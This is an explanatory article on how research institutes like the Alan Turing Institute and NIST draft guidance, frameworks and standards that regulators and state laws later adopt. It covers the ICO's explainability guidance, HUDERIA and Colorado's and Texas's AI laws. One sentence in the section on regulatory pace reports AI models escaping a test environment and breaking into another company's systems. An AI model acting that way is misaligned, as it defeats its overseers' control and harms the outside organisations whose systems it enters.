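# Technical research institutes that write rules for the regulators they advise

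## Research institutes, regulators and the kinds of rule they produce

Governments supervise artificial intelligence (AI) through regulators and research institutes. A regulator is a public authority that can investigate, issue orders or impose fines under a statute. A research institute is a publicly funded technical body that studies, measures or tests, and it cannot punish anyone who breaks a rule. Research institutes still write much of the detailed text that regulators, courts and government buyers use. This text covers, for example, how an organisation should explain an algorithm's decision or how a laboratory should test a model for dangerous abilities.

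The rules an institute writes are not formally binding, but a company that ignores them may lose a legal defence, a government contract or permission to launch a product. The institute itself cannot fine anyone, and its rules can have these effects even if no legislature has voted on them.

### Who writes and who enforces

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, relies on public money, so a 2026 midterm review graded it on value to the taxpayer, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The institute can research, advise and publish, but it cannot inspect companies or give them orders.

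The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator, and it gets most of its income from a data protection fee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office*. It can investigate and issue fines, but it cannot veto a new AI product, as its executive director William Malcolm told members of Parliament in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the office became the Information Commission, with the same role and powers. DCMS, the UK ministry for digital matters, announced the change in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Guidance issued before then still carries the ICO's initials.

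The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federally funded agency of the US Department of Commerce. It publishes measurement methods, guidelines and frameworks, but cannot fine companies for disregarding them.

The AI safety institutes, government technical bodies that test advanced AI models, are newer than any of these (several have dropped the word "safety" from their names). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body in the Cabinet Office. In October 2026 the government gave it a further £120 million for testing and for developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It tests leading models before release in collaboration with the companies that make them, but it cannot stop a release.

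Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is a unit of NIST and shares its federal funding. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit signs voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards, but the agreements give it no power to make developers sign.

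The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does the technical work of a safety institute but also enforces the EU's AI Act, a difference already clear in *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them, and companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

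### The ladder of legal force

For someone deciding whether to follow a text, what matters is the price of ignoring it. Six kinds of text make a rough ladder.

Research reports are the least binding documents these institutes produce, because they present findings without requiring anyone to act on them. The AI Security Institute, for example, measured how well AI models perform hacking tasks and found that two leading open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who thinks the measurement is wrong doesn't have to explain why.

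Guidance explains how to comply with a law but is not itself binding. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute jointly issued *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which gives organisations practical advice on explaining such decisions to the people they affect. Data protection law is binding, however, and the ICO also decides whether to open a case, so a careful lawyer will read the guidance as a forecast of how the ICO will apply the law. Guidance matters more where cases are rare. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had issued guidance and avoided enforcement. That is no longer quite true of Ofcom, which by February 2026 was investigating the social network X over its chatbot Grok.

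The voluntary framework comes next. It is a method for managing risk that an organisation may adopt or ignore. The standard example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), first published in January 2023 and now mentioned in some US state laws. Ranking frameworks above guidance is debatable, since guidance has a statute behind it from the start and a framework has none. The argument for ranking them higher is that a framework's method does not depend on any one country's statute, so a legislature or a government buyer can more easily adopt it whole.

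A technical standard is a specification precise enough that an outsider can check whether a product or an organisation meets it. Standards bodies, many of them private and full of industry members, adopt standards by agreement, but a public laboratory may write the first draft. NIST runs a consortium of outside organisations, and one of its six task groups works on a "zero draft" for AI testing and evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standard-setting in the United States.) A zero draft is an early text that NIST can give to a standards body. The body's committee may rewrite all of it, but starts from NIST's choice of what to measure.

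A statutory code is a code that an Act requires and that courts and the regulator must take into account. The ICO's proposed code of practice on AI would be one. The law firm Slaughter and May urged companies to comment on it because asking for clarity always carries the risk of a text that "sets unhelpful positions in stone". The warning is fair, because a company can argue its way around guidance more easily than around a code that a court has to start from.

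The highest level of rule is the statute, here the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for other breaches, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

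Other bodies can give an institute's text legal consequences without changing its wording. A legislature can name a voluntary framework in an Act, a government buyer can copy a guideline into a contract, and a regulator can adopt a testing method as its own. Ignoring the text, which previously carried no penalty, can then lead to a lost lawsuit. The institute may have had no part in the decision, and may have written the text for a different purpose.

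### Why regulators look outside for authors

Part of the reason is that UK data protection law is a set of principles that mention no particular technology. That is why it has lasted, but it also means somebody has to work out how it applies to a language model. Malcolm gave the committee an example. People have a right to have their personal data deleted, but a trained model cannot delete a piece of data on request, so someone has to judge which blocks, safeguards and filters would give effect to the right instead. Lawyers cannot make that judgment without knowing how the filters behave, and few regulators employ many people who know this.

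In the same hearing, in February 2026, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze said it had around 60 in-house experts in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, a cut of 35% according to its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson. Computer Weekly summed up the regulators' evidence as showing that a lack of money and capacity held them back, not a lack of statutory powers. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, wrote that complaints to the ICO had reached unprecedented volumes and that the new Commission replacing it would inherit "a serious capacity issue". Working through a backlog of complaints leaves staff less time to write test methods.

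The EU's AI Office is small for a body that supervises every major developer selling into Europe, though counts of its staff vary with the units included. It had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August. Politis counted 71 across that unit and the one for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts due in 2027; Fortune (2026) gave the expansion as 38. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, more than twice as many as the EU's model evaluation unit, but unlike the AI Office it cannot fine developers.

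Pay is only part of the reason for such shortages, although it is the usual explanation. *AI Safety Institutes* pointed out that public bodies have to compete for engineers with generously funded AI companies, and the ICO has to match market rates for technical skill while following civil service pay guidance. But the institutes are also publicly funded, and they have hired people whom the regulators have not. UK AISI opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent, and its staff describe it as a kind of start-up inside government. It can also offer researchers full-time work on the newest models, which probably matters to someone taking a pay cut. The AI Office is also constrained by rules that have little to do with salary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that its staff must be EU citizens and that pressure for a balance among 27 nationalities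 slows each appointment.

All three UK regulators also raised the issue of pace at the hearing. Stephenson gave the example of live facial recognition, which was first used in 2016 but which the government was only beginning to think about regulating ten years later. The EU has delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, drawing on New York Times reporting, that the case fell into a grey area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. An institute can work faster. CAISSI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and moved on to GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Working quickly is easier for a body whose conclusions are not binding, since it need not defend each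 one in court.

Access to the models is the last reason, and perhaps the strongest in Britain. Neither the ICO nor the equality regulator approves AI products in advance, so they mostly deal with products already on sale, although organisations must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of data. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release, but it relies on companies to grant it access. *AI Safety Institutes* warned that the access companies volunteer, typically the ability to send a model queries, may be too shallow for a thorough evaluation. The EU chose to make access compulsory, but it still needed outside experts. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) explained that the Act's scientific panel, now 60 independent experts, supports the AI Office and, at their request, national authorities. The AI Office can also appoint panel members to evaluate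 a model on its behalf, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### When technical advice makes policy

In Malcolm's deletion problem, an engineer can measure how often a filter lets a person's data slip out of a model, but no measurement can settle how many slips the law should tolerate before the right to deletion means nothing. A document on "effective filtering" will very likely answer both questions in the same paragraph, with a number, which will make the judgment about what to tolerate look like a finding.

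Scholars described the role of technical advisers in making policy long before anyone regulated AI. In *The Fifth Branch: Science Advisers as Policymakers* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advised US agencies on health and the environment. She argued that they had become a fifth branch of government, helping to make policy while presenting their work as science.

"Regulatory science" is science that people do because it is needed for a rule. Nerlich (2014) traced the phrase back at least to a 1986 book on cancer policy, and Jasanoff used it to mark a contrast with ordinary research. Research scientists can leave a question open until the evidence comes in, but regulatory scientists must give a sound and usable answer for a pending decision. Jasanoff explained in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that because this work must meet both scientific and political demands, scientists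 can call it hasty and politicians can call it biased.

"Boundary work", a phrase Jasanoff took from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, means drawing the line between science and policy, and so determining who decides a question. Experts settle questions that count as science, and ministers or voters settle those that count as policy. Jasanoff argues that no such line exists beforehand and that people draw it while giving advice. Scientists, officials and interest groups all take part, as Jasanoff described in an earlier paper, and each has a stake in where the line falls. A regulator under pressure may be glad to call a hard choice technical, while a company that dislikes the result may argue that the choice was political.

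Jasanoff's argument about authorship applies more strongly to AI, because her advisers mostly reviewed rules that an agency had drafted, whereas NIST and the Alan Turing Institute draft the text themselves. Her argument about disguise applies less strongly, because some of the stated aims are plainly policy rather than findings. CAISSI's published tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is the centre's abbreviation for super intelligence), and in March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the adoption of AI throughout the American economy among its aims. Policy choices are harder to recognise in narrower technical work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Any such measurement needs a comparison group, and the result will depend on whether that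 group consists of novices or trained biologists, and whether they have a search engine. An expert can defend each of these choices on technical grounds, but each also affects how dangerous a model appears to whoever later writes a limit into law.

Scientists can still have a role in regulation, and Jasanoff asked how to give them a stronger voice without handing them control of policy. Jasanoff (2020), in *Judgment Under Siege*, argued that most of the risks that states now manage have no single correct assessment. Some AI questions are surely simpler, such as whether a model can find a known software flaw, which has a yes-or-no answer. The problem is accountability, the theme of Jasanoff (2013), *Watching the Watchers*. People can challenge a regulator's fine in court, but an institute's draft only goes out for comment, and a few dozen specialists may reply. The text can then have no effect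 for years, and its assumptions are fixed by the time a legislature or a buyer adopts it.

Anyone who meets such a text in a law, a contract or a test therefore has to find out how it gained its force, what its authors left out when they turned a legal or moral demand into something measurable, and whom they depended on for money, staff and access to the models while writing it.

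## Joint guidance by the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and the Turing published jointly in May 2020, is probably the best-documented British case of a research institute writing a regulator's guidance. The two bodies also published much of the research and public comments behind it, so readers can trace where the content came from.

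### A commission from the government

In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, published an independent report on growing the UK's AI industry. Among other measures to get firms to take up AI, they recommended that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining the decisions of AI systems. The government adopted the idea in April 2018 in its AI Sector Deal, a policy agreement with the industry, and told the two bodies to "work together to develop guidance". Because this instruction came from a policy paper and not from an Act, no court has ever had a duty to consider the guidance.

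The ICO and the Turing described the first year of their joint work, Project ExplAIn, in an interim report, *Project explAIn* (2019). The ICO co-commissioned the public research, took notes at meetings with industry and later ran the consultation. The Turing hosted those meetings and brought in academics from digital ethics, public policy and data science. Its ethics fellow David Leslie chaired the session for data scientists, and Carl Wiper, a manager at the ICO, chaired the one for lawyers and data protection officers.

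Who wrote which chapter is harder to establish. The guidance carries both names, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI Workbook* describes it only as "co-produced". The long technical passages on choosing a model that people can interpret look like the Turing's work. But the ICO had its own AI researcher at the time, Reuben Binns, who was leading the design of a method for auditing AI systems, so the regulator did more than endorse text written by the Turing.

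### Thirty-six jurors and three imaginary systems

Hardly anyone had studied what people want from an explanation of an AI decision, so the project started with two citizens' juries. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears expert witnesses for several days and then reaches a view. The ICO shared the cost and the design with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which wanted to know what the public thought of AI in health care. The organisers picked 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester to match the population of England by gender, age, ethnicity and education. They also asked candidates how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions, so that the juries would match the spread of opinion in a national survey.

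Each jury sat for five days in early 2019. On the first two days the jurors heard one witness on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one on the law, one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They then worked through four cases: diagnosing a stroke, shortlisting job applicants, matching donated kidneys to patients, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each case the organisation could choose one of three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, B was right 85% of the time and explained them partly, and C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

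The jurors voted separately online at the end of each case, according to HeRC, a health data research centre in Manchester. Most chose system C in both medical cases. They wanted a fast and correct diagnosis or match, and said a patient could do little with an explanation when the factors behind it "are not changeable". In recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors thought explanations important and tended to choose A or B. A rejected applicant could use an explanation to challenge the decision or do better next time, and an organisation could use one to show that it had not been biased. No juror thought every AI decision needed explaining, and only one wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker would not normally give one.

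The jurors' preference for accuracy over explanation in medicine is weak evidence, for reasons that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute give. Some experts regard the trade-off as false, because there are ways to explain very accurate systems. The organisers also left out how robust the systems were, and their questions encouraged jurors to think like the majority of patients, whom the system diagnoses correctly. Some people at the industry meetings asked whether jurors would have voted the same way if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis. The difference in answers between the cases is stronger evidence. The same jurors chose from the same three systems each time, so context clearly mattered to them.

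Three roundtables in March 2019 gathered industry's views, with 43 of the 57 participants coming from the private sector. Participants found the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Several senior executives said that when organisations call explanation technically impossible, the real obstacle is usually cost. Participants also asked that the guidance not be too prescriptive and that it separate legal requirements from good practice.

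### What changed between draft and final text

The ICO opened a consultation on a full draft of the guidance in December 2019, some months later than planned, and closed it on 24 January 2020. According to its summary (ICO, 2020), it received 42 survey answers and 26 other responses. Most were favourable, with 34 of 39 respondents finding the principles helpful and 26 of 29 saying they could feasibly produce the policies the draft described. However, half did not feel confident about training their staff to interpret an AI system's output.

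Several respondents had also misread the draft as an account of how to comply with data protection law, when it was meant as good practice. Phrases such as "you will need to produce all the documentation" had encouraged this misreading. Many others believed that they had to give every affected person all the information listed, which they feared would expose trade secrets or help people to game the system.

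The revised guidance has new wording on its status and makes clear that organisations should consider the listed information but need not include it in every explanation. It renames the "steps" as "tasks", because an organisation need not do them in order, and moves some of the technical detail into an annexe. It also adds advice for organisations that buy AI systems, which the draft had largely overlooked, and expands the thin section on training staff.

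The Turing Institute and the ICO declined to add anything to the guidance on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a question that 36 people had spent five days on. The ICO replied that the topic belonged in its separate framework for auditing AI.

The ICO also told respondents that the types of explanation in the guidance came from the jurors' answers, which gives the juries too much credit. The jurors gave reasons for wanting an explanation, and the ICO and the Turing turned these into a classification. The interim report had acknowledged that nobody asked the jurors about the content, format or timing of explanations, and that mapping their reasons onto types would need further work. The report itself proposed a list of types, on the grounds that organisations would need something to choose from if every explanation had to fit its context.

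### The content and the law behind it

The finished guidance has three parts. Part 1, for data protection officers and compliance teams, defines the concepts. Part 2, for technical teams, covers choosing a model and using extra tools to extract reasons from "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot read directly. Part 3, for senior management, covers roles, policies and documentation.

The guidance mainly interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. When the guidance was written, Articles 13 to 15 gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 gave them a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if the effects were legal or similarly significant. Where an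 exception applied, they had a right to obtain human intervention. A right to an explanation of a particular decision appeared only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding.

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute developed six types of explanation from this limited basis. The last column of the table gives the closest provision in 2020 law for each type, though some match only loosely.

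| Type | What the organisation explains | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Articles 13–15 on the logic involved; Recital 71 |
| Responsibility | Who developed, manages and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Article 22(3) on human intervention |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | Articles 13–15 |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Article 5 on fair processing |
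| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Article 5 on accuracy and security, which concerns personal data and not predictions |
| Impact | Steps taken to consider and monitor effects on the person and on society | Articles 13–15 on likely consequences; Article 35 on impact assessments |

Each type comes in two forms. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and managed its system properly. An outcome-based explanation concerns one decision about one person. A lender giving a process-based fairness explanation would describe how it tested its scoring model for bias; for the outcome-based one it would tell an applicant whether the model had treated her like similar applicants. (A later section takes up what the six types leave out.)

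Four principles apply to all the types of explanation: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context and reflect on impacts. The first two restate the GDPR fairly closely. In the 2019 draft, the ICO linked transparency to Recital 60, on fair and transparent processing, and accountability to Article 5, according to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI*. The principle on context came from the juries and roundtables, and involves looking at the field, the stakes, the data, the urgency and the audience. The principle on impacts was added between June and December 2019. Under it, organisations are expected to show that their use of AI will not harm the wellbeing of individuals or wider society, which is wording more typical of AI ethics than of data protection.

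The guidance goes furthest beyond the statute in its scope. Article 22 applied only to decisions in which no human had a meaningful part, but the guidance also covers decisions that AI merely assists. If a bank employee reads a credit score and then refuses the loan herself, the guidance still recommends explaining how the score influenced her, although the law imposes at most a general duty of transparency.

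### Its force in practice

The ICO and the Turing wrote in the guidance that it is "not a statutory code of practice" or a complete guide to data protection compliance. But when the interim report came out, Hubbard (2019) wrote on behalf of the ICO, in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, that the guidance "will inform our assessment methodology" for auditing AI. An organisation that ignored the non-binding guidance could therefore still face the same expectations in an audit.

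There is no public record of an ICO investigation, audit, fine or tribunal ruling that relied on the guidance. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft assessment of its newer proposals, describes the closest case, a set of ICO audits of AI recruitment tools. Auditors found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics and tools that guessed gender or ethnicity from names, and they found that candidates learned little about these practices. Proper fairness and data explanations would have revealed them, but the ICO's summary treats the practices as risks under data protection law and does not mention the guidance.

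Part of the reason is that the old Article 22 was narrow. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10% of large ones did, and the ICO noted that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. Some of them are probably wrong, and guidance on explaining AI decisions can do little for an organisation that doesn't think it makes any. The ICO's later research on recruitment, as summarised in Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), found that many employers were likely making solely automated decisions without properly telling candidates, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge that they were doing so.

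Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*, reported that the ICO had consulted 56 organisations that use AI and personal data to make decisions about customers. The organisations found the guidance clear and of high quality but too long, and smaller firms thought the detail suited larger ones. The ICO added a short summary and promised case studies. Hackston concluded that the guidance was "having a material impact" on those who took part. However, the ICO was reviewing its own guidance and consulted the organisations that give explanations, not the people who receive them, so the review cannot show whether applicants and patients understood decisions any better.

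The Greek data protection authority hosts a copy of the October 2022 version of the guidance. Leslie attached the guidance to his comments on a NIST draft about explainable AI, and the Alan Turing Institute teaches the six types in its course material.

### The 2025 Act and the code to come

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects much more freely, as long as they provide safeguards, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Explanations matter more under the new rules, because people who cannot object to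 automation itself need to know why a decision went against them before they can contest it.

After the Act passed, the ICO put a notice on *Explaining decisions made with AI* saying it was under review. By July 2026 the notice on Part 2 had changed and mentioned only that the Act's data protection provisions were in force. The wording of the passage on the document's status had barely changed since 2022. The guidance therefore remains in place, although part of the law it interprets is no longer in force.

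On 31 March 2026 the ICO published new draft guidance on automated decision-making, and took comments until 29 May. The new Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decisions made about them, let them put their case, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. According to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of the draft, the first requirement means explaining each decision individually, and repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. For example, someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

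This is close to the outcome-based form of the 2020 rationale and data explanations, but it now rests on a binding article instead of a recital. The ICO's recent guidance is also careful to use "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, a distinction that confused people in 2019. Organisations must therefore give a concise rationale and should use a system that keeps an audit trail. The list of what they must tell the person affected omits effects on wider society and the fairness and safety explanations, which are mostly about how an organisation built its system. The draft also covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the 2020 text remains the fuller advice on explaining AI-assisted decisions.

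Ministers have also required a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, through regulations made on 16 April 2026 that came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code must include a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance in the summer of 2026 and the code to take effect in 2027. The guidance is late, as the ICO still listed its AI and automated-decision guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November.

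In 2020 the ICO had to satisfy only itself, the Turing and the government, which had asked for the work. The procedure for a statutory code is far more demanding. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, as amended, the regulator must consult the Secretary of State and publish a draft. It must then set up a panel of subject experts and people whom the code is likely to affect, or their representatives, and publish who they are and why it chose them. If it rejects one of the panel's recommendations, it must publicly explain why. Either House of Parliament can then block the code within 40 days. Once the code is in force, courts must take it into account, as they would any statutory code, but breaking it does not by itself make anyone liable.

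The Turing has no announced part in any of this. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported that preparation for the code was under way, but neither it nor the overview of the ICO's draft guidance names an outside co-author. The ICO could still appoint a Turing researcher to the panel, but advising on a draft would be a much smaller role than the one the institute had in 2019.

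Limited capacity may be part of the reason, though the ICO has not said so. Before settling on its draft, the ICO compared four options. The most ambitious would have set out the degrees of automation in detail and commissioned a review of technical measures that help organisations comply, the sort of work a research institute does. The ICO rated that option highest for public confidence but red for deliverability, partly because it might overburden the ICO and the organisations it regulates. It chose a plainer legal update as an interim solution until the code is ready.

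### HUDERIA, a method for the Council of Europe

While the ICO was consulting British firms, the Turing was also working with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Council was preparing a treaty on AI and wanted a way to assess how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Leslie, Burr, Aitken and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems*, which the Turing prepared for the Council's committee on AI.

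The proposal had four linked processes. A project team would first analyse the risks that come with the system's setting, then identify and consult the people the system might affect. Next, the team would assess the system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a step known as HUDERIA. Finally, it would write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it had dealt with the risks it found. Safety engineers use assurance cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and the Turing wanted AI developers to do the same for rights.

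The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. The methodology kept the opening risk analysis, the consultation of affected people and the impact assessment from the Turing's proposal. The fourth element became a plan for mitigating the risks, and the assurance case was no longer a separate stage. The committee left the more detailed tools, which had made up much of the proposal, to a companion document.

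HUDERIA is not legally binding in itself. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty, binds the states that ratify it, and Article 16 requires them to ensure that the risks of AI systems are assessed and mitigated. States can use HUDERIA for this, adapt it or choose another method. The Council of Europe, unlike the ICO, cannot fine companies, so HUDERIA will bind a developer only where a law or contract names it.

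## State laws that refer to NIST's AI framework

Several American states have written NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into laws that bind companies. Colorado (in 2024) and Texas and Montana (both in 2025) referred to it by name, while California and New York required developers to explain how they use recognised standards in general. The laws differ considerably in what a company gains by following the framework. Colorado's law, the most ambitious, never took effect.

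### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defence bill. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress told NIST to define qualities including safety, privacy, fairness and explainability, and barred it from requiring particular products.

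NIST began work on the framework in July 2021 with a request for information, which invited the public to answer its questions in writing. It published a concept paper that December, a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August, and held three public workshops. Technology companies, trade associations, universities and civil liberties groups commented, and NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. It released the finished framework on 26 January 2023, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, almost four weeks after Congress's deadline.

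This consultation was much wider than the ICO's on explaining AI decisions, which drew 68 responses. But the commenters were discussing a voluntary framework, and a company lawyer may accept a vague phrase there that she would oppose in a bill. Sixteen months after the release, Colorado's legislators put the framework into a bill.

### What the framework contains

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful biases under control. NIST accepts that these can conflict, for instance when protecting privacy makes a system less accurate, and leaves the organisation to settle such conflicts.

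Most of the framework's detail comes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. Under "govern", it writes its policies, trains its staff and decides who is responsible for the tool. Under "map", it records what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and considers whether to use it at all. Under "measure", it tests the tool, perhaps by comparing how often men and women reach the shortlist. Under "manage", it ranks the problems, fixes or accepts each one, and plans how to switch the tool off if something goes badly wrong.

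NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result and leave the method open. Under one subcategory, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. It sets no numerical limit on bias, because NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation and applicable laws. The employer could therefore work through all 72 subcategories and still keep a tool that shortlists fewer women. This flexibility is reasonable in voluntary advice, but it becomes a problem when a court has to decide whether a company has "complied".

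A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, industry or technology. An employer could write one for hiring, or compare a profile of its current practice with one of its target. The most important profile in law is NIST's own Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, such as confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests about 200 actions to manage them.

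Nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF, and NIST does not audit the organisations that use it. By contrast, a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that legislators often name alongside the AI RMF.

### Colorado's duty and defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made NIST's AI framework part of a duty and part of a defence.

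The duty applied to deployers, meaning companies that use an AI system, if the system made or substantially influenced decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. A deployer had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both unlawful unequal treatment and an unlawful unequal impact on a protected group. It also had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the guidance in the latest version of the AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001, or in another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. Whether the programme was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data.

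The law's wording is looser than a duty to align the programme with a recognised framework, which is how Fryc describes it in *Incentives or Obligations*. A small recruitment firm could have departed from NIST's text and argued that its size made the departure reasonable, and some deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need a programme.

A deployer that carried out every duty in the section on deployers, including yearly impact assessments and notices to the people affected, gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The court would assume that the deployer had been careful unless the attorney general produced evidence that it had not.

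The defence was an affirmative one, so a company had to prove two things to escape liability. First, it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Second, it had otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework that was strict enough, or with a framework the attorney general had designated.

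IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that the company had to prove the defence and could use it only against the attorney general. The defence would not have applied if a rejected applicant had sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### Texas's defence without a duty

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional misuses of AI, including unlawful discrimination and inciting people to harm themselves. It does not require private companies to run a risk management programme. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

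The Texas provision is narrower than Fryc's summary, which describes it as a defence for companies that comply with the AI RMF or another recognised framework. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route depends on a framework, so a company that finds its own violation through red teaming can use the defence without having followed the AI RMF. The Act also refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, not the main AI RMF. A company whose system is not generative, such as a credit-scoring model, would therefore probably have to rely on the alternative of "another" recognised framework, which very likely includes the main AI RMF.

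### The same programme in two courts

Suppose the employer from the earlier example runs a full AI RMF programme. An internal review finds that its ranking tool has been marking down applicants over 50, and the employer corrects the tool. The attorney general then sues. The table compares how the case would be treated in Texas now and in Colorado if the 2024 Act had taken effect.

| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 Act |
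|---|---|---|
| What the attorney general must show | The employer intended to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough | The employer failed to take reasonable care against a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination |
| How the employer found the problem | Its own internal review is enough, if it also followed a framework | Its own internal review is enough |
| Whether it must have cured the problem | No, though the attorney general must first give it 60 days to do so | Yes |
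| Which framework it must have followed | The latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | The latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative at least as strict as the Act |
| How closely | "Substantially" | The Act has no such qualifier |

In Texas the employer will probably win without needing the defence, because it didn't mean to mark down older applicants and there is no violation without intent. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists the intent requirement among the ways Texas softened its original bill. The defence would matter in the rarer case where a manager deliberately sets the tool to screen out older people and an audit catches him. The employer would then have to prove that the audit was a real review process and that the company had substantially followed a recognised framework. Its AI RMF records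 would be the natural evidence.

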